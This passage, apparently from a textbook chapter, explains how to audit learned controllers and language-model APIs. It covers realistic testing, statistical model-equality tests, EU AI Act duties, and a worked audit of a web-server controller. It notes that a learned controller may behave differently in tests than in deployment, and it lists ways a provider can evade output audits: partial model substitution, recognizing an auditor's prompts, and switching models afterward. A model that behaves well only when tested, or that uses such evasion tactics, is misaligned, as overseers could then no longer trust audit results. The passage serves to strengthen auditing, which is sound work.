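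For the Volkswagens, D was close to 1, since hardly anyone drives for twenty minutes without turning the steering wheel. If the web servers' floor allows 1 breach in 1,000 windows, a test with no careless behaviour can establish that limit for normal use only if D is at most 0.001. An artificial test is unlikely to be that realistic.

The auditor should measure normal operation wherever possible, and choose which days and servers to examine only after the period has ended. If test requests are necessary, they should be copies of real ones, arrive at irregular times from ordinary addresses, and take the same route as users' requests. The controller must not receive any signal that marks them as tests. Staff should not know the schedule either, because they could switch to the fallback during the tests.

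A learned controller can behave differently in tests than in deployment without anyone intending it. If its training included the load pattern used in acceptance tests, it may have learned to respect the performance floor only under that pattern.

### Auditing through outputs alone

A customer of a language-model service cannot put a meter inside it. Several companies may offer the same open model, and any of them could cut costs by storing its weights at lower precision or by running a smaller model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test for such changes that needs only the service's answers:

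1. The auditor sends the same 20 to 25 prompts, about ten times each, to the service and to a trusted copy of the model.
2. A program compares pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they have the same character.
3. It adds the average match within the trusted answers to the average match within the service's answers, then subtracts twice the average match between the two sets.
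4. It repeats the calculation on two sets from the trusted copy to find out how large a result chance alone produces.

Suppose answers match in 40% of positions within the trusted set, 50% within the service's set and 35% between the sets. The distance is 0.4 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.35 = 0.2. If both sets came from the same model, the distance would be about zero.

In simulations, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as lower precision or a hidden watermark. It was much weaker at detecting a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints, each a company's version of a Llama model, in the summer of 2024. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published. With the false-alarm limit set at 1%, chance alone would produce fewer than one such result on average. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

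A difference does not prove that the answers are worse. On programming tasks, the distance between two services explained only about 39% of the variation in their accuracy gap. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

In 2025, Cai and colleagues evaluated such tests against providers who try to evade them. They found that subtle changes were hard to detect from text alone, as were model substitutions made only some of the time. They also examined trusted hardware, which can issue a signed statement of the program it is running but requires the provider's cooperation.

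Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied unofficial resellers of models such as GPT-5 and Gemini in *Real Money, Fake Models*. They found 17 such services used in 187 research papers and tested 24 endpoints from three of them. Eleven endpoints (45.83%) failed a fingerprint test, which identifies a model from its answers to specially written questions, and three more deviated substantially. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. These rates do not show that the market has worsened since 2024, because the 2024 study covered established companies. A fingerprint match is only probabilistic evidence of which model is running.

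A provider could defeat these tests in at least three ways. It could send only some requests to a cheaper model. The distance that Gao and colleagues measure shrinks with the square of the substituted share, so replacing 10% of answers produces 1% of the distance that replacing all of them would. Detecting the substitution then takes about 100 times as many answers, or 25,000 instead of 250. A provider could also recognize the auditor's prompts or account and answer those requests with the real model, as Volkswagen's software did with emissions tests. Or it could switch models after the audit. Zhang and colleagues warn that passing once doesn't show what an endpoint will serve later. Customers can make all three harder by drawing prompts from their own daily traffic and repeating the test at random times.

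When a service openly uses a learned router, an auditor has to grade the service's answers against its quality floor. An equality test is unsuitable because the router changes the answers by design.

### Legal duties in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act, a law from 2024, places its main duties on "high-risk" systems. In critical infrastructure, these are AI systems that serve as safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Three of the duties closely match the work described so far:

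- **Robustness.** Article 15 requires suitable accuracy and robustness throughout a system's life, and control of harmful feedback loops if it keeps learning after release.
- **Logging.** Article 12 requires systems to record events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and the organizations using the systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months.
- **Monitoring after release.** *Article 72* requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform in use.

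None of these duties yet applies in practice to a learned controller. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026, partly because technical standards were late. Article 72 is outside the postponed chapter, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems are also postponed.

| Date | What applies |
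|---|---|
| Since 2 February 2025 | Organizations that provide or use any AI system must support AI literacy among their staff, a duty the Omnibus has since softened |
| 2 September 2027 | The European Commission must have published guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for critical infrastructure |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for safety components of regulated products, such as lifts |

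The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that only one of the harmonized standards for high-risk systems has appeared. That standard covers quality management, so providers still have none for robustness or logging.

Many resource controllers will not face these duties. Under the Omnibus, a system used only for performance optimization or efficiency, with no bearing on safety, is not a safety component. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page classes a fire-alarm controller in a cloud data centre as high-risk, but not network optimization or load prediction. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald on the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, the infrastructure category covers only operators that governments have designated as critical entities.

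The exclusion does not cover a system whose failure would endanger health and safety, which counts as a safety component even if its purpose is to save energy. The web servers' controller would almost certainly be exempt, but a controller that could leave a district without heating in winter might not be.

Systems already in use before 2 December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly. However, McCann FitzGerald notes that systems used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The European Union's explanation of this exemption does not mention retraining, so operators who retrain an exempt controller every month cannot be sure that it stays exempt.

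For now, duties to report incidents matter more. Under the EU's NIS2 Directive, medium-sized and large operators of cloud services, data centres and energy networks must give a first warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, whether or not a learned controller caused it.

### An audit of the web servers

The auditor chose the 28-day audit period after it had ended. The learned controller ran 950 servers, and 50 randomly chosen servers stayed on the baseline. The auditor applies the fleet limit to the 950 alone, which allows 273 breaches a day. Including servers that the controller does not run would make its performance look better than it was. The auditor recounted breaches from the load balancer's raw log and took power readings from meters on the racks.

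| Requirement | Operators' report | Auditor's finding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete record of 7,660,800 windows | Complete | 280 windows missing, at most 20 on any day | Usable |
| At most 273 breaches a day | 251 on the worst day | 341, 318 and 290 on three successive days; at most 236 on the others | Missed |
| At most 20 breaches per server in 28 days | 19 on the worst server | More than 20 on four servers, with 31 on the worst | Missed |
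| Never more than two breaches in a row | Met | Met | Met |
| Full frequency above 75 requests a second | Met | Met in all 9,120 such windows | Met |
| Energy saving (no minimum set) | 15%, or 30.2 MWh | 13.3%, or 24.9 MWh | Overstated |

The missing windows do not affect the daily results. At most 20 windows were missing on any day, and counting all of them as breaches would raise a count of 236 only to 256.

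The operators' breach counts were too low because their program checked only finished requests, although requests that fail or never finish also count under the specification. The operators also overstated the saving. They compared the learned controller's 255 W with 300 W from a busier period, instead of with the 294 W that the held-out servers drew during the audit, and they calculated the saving as if the controller ran on all 1,000 servers.

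According to the version log, a retrained policy went live on the evening before the three bad days, and the operators withdrew it after the third. The held-out servers had no breaches on those days, but would have had about 50 at the learned controller's breach rate. Heavier traffic is therefore not a plausible explanation, and the new policy is the likely cause.

The operators asked the auditor to leave out the three days because they resulted from a faulty release. The auditor refused, since the specification makes no exception for new versions and users still received slow service. Over the whole period, the controller breached the floor in 0.074% of windows, which would have satisfied a monthly limit of 0.1%, but the specification sets a daily limit.

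The auditor concludes that the operators did not keep the floor. The specification limits the actual number of breaches, and the log contains more than it allows, so the auditor does not need a confidence interval. The earlier policy may stay in use, since it met the fleet limit on the other 25 days. The four servers with too many breaches must return to full frequency until engineers have inspected them, and the retrained policy must go through staged release before it runs again. The operators must also correct their counting program, after which the auditor will examine another 28 days.
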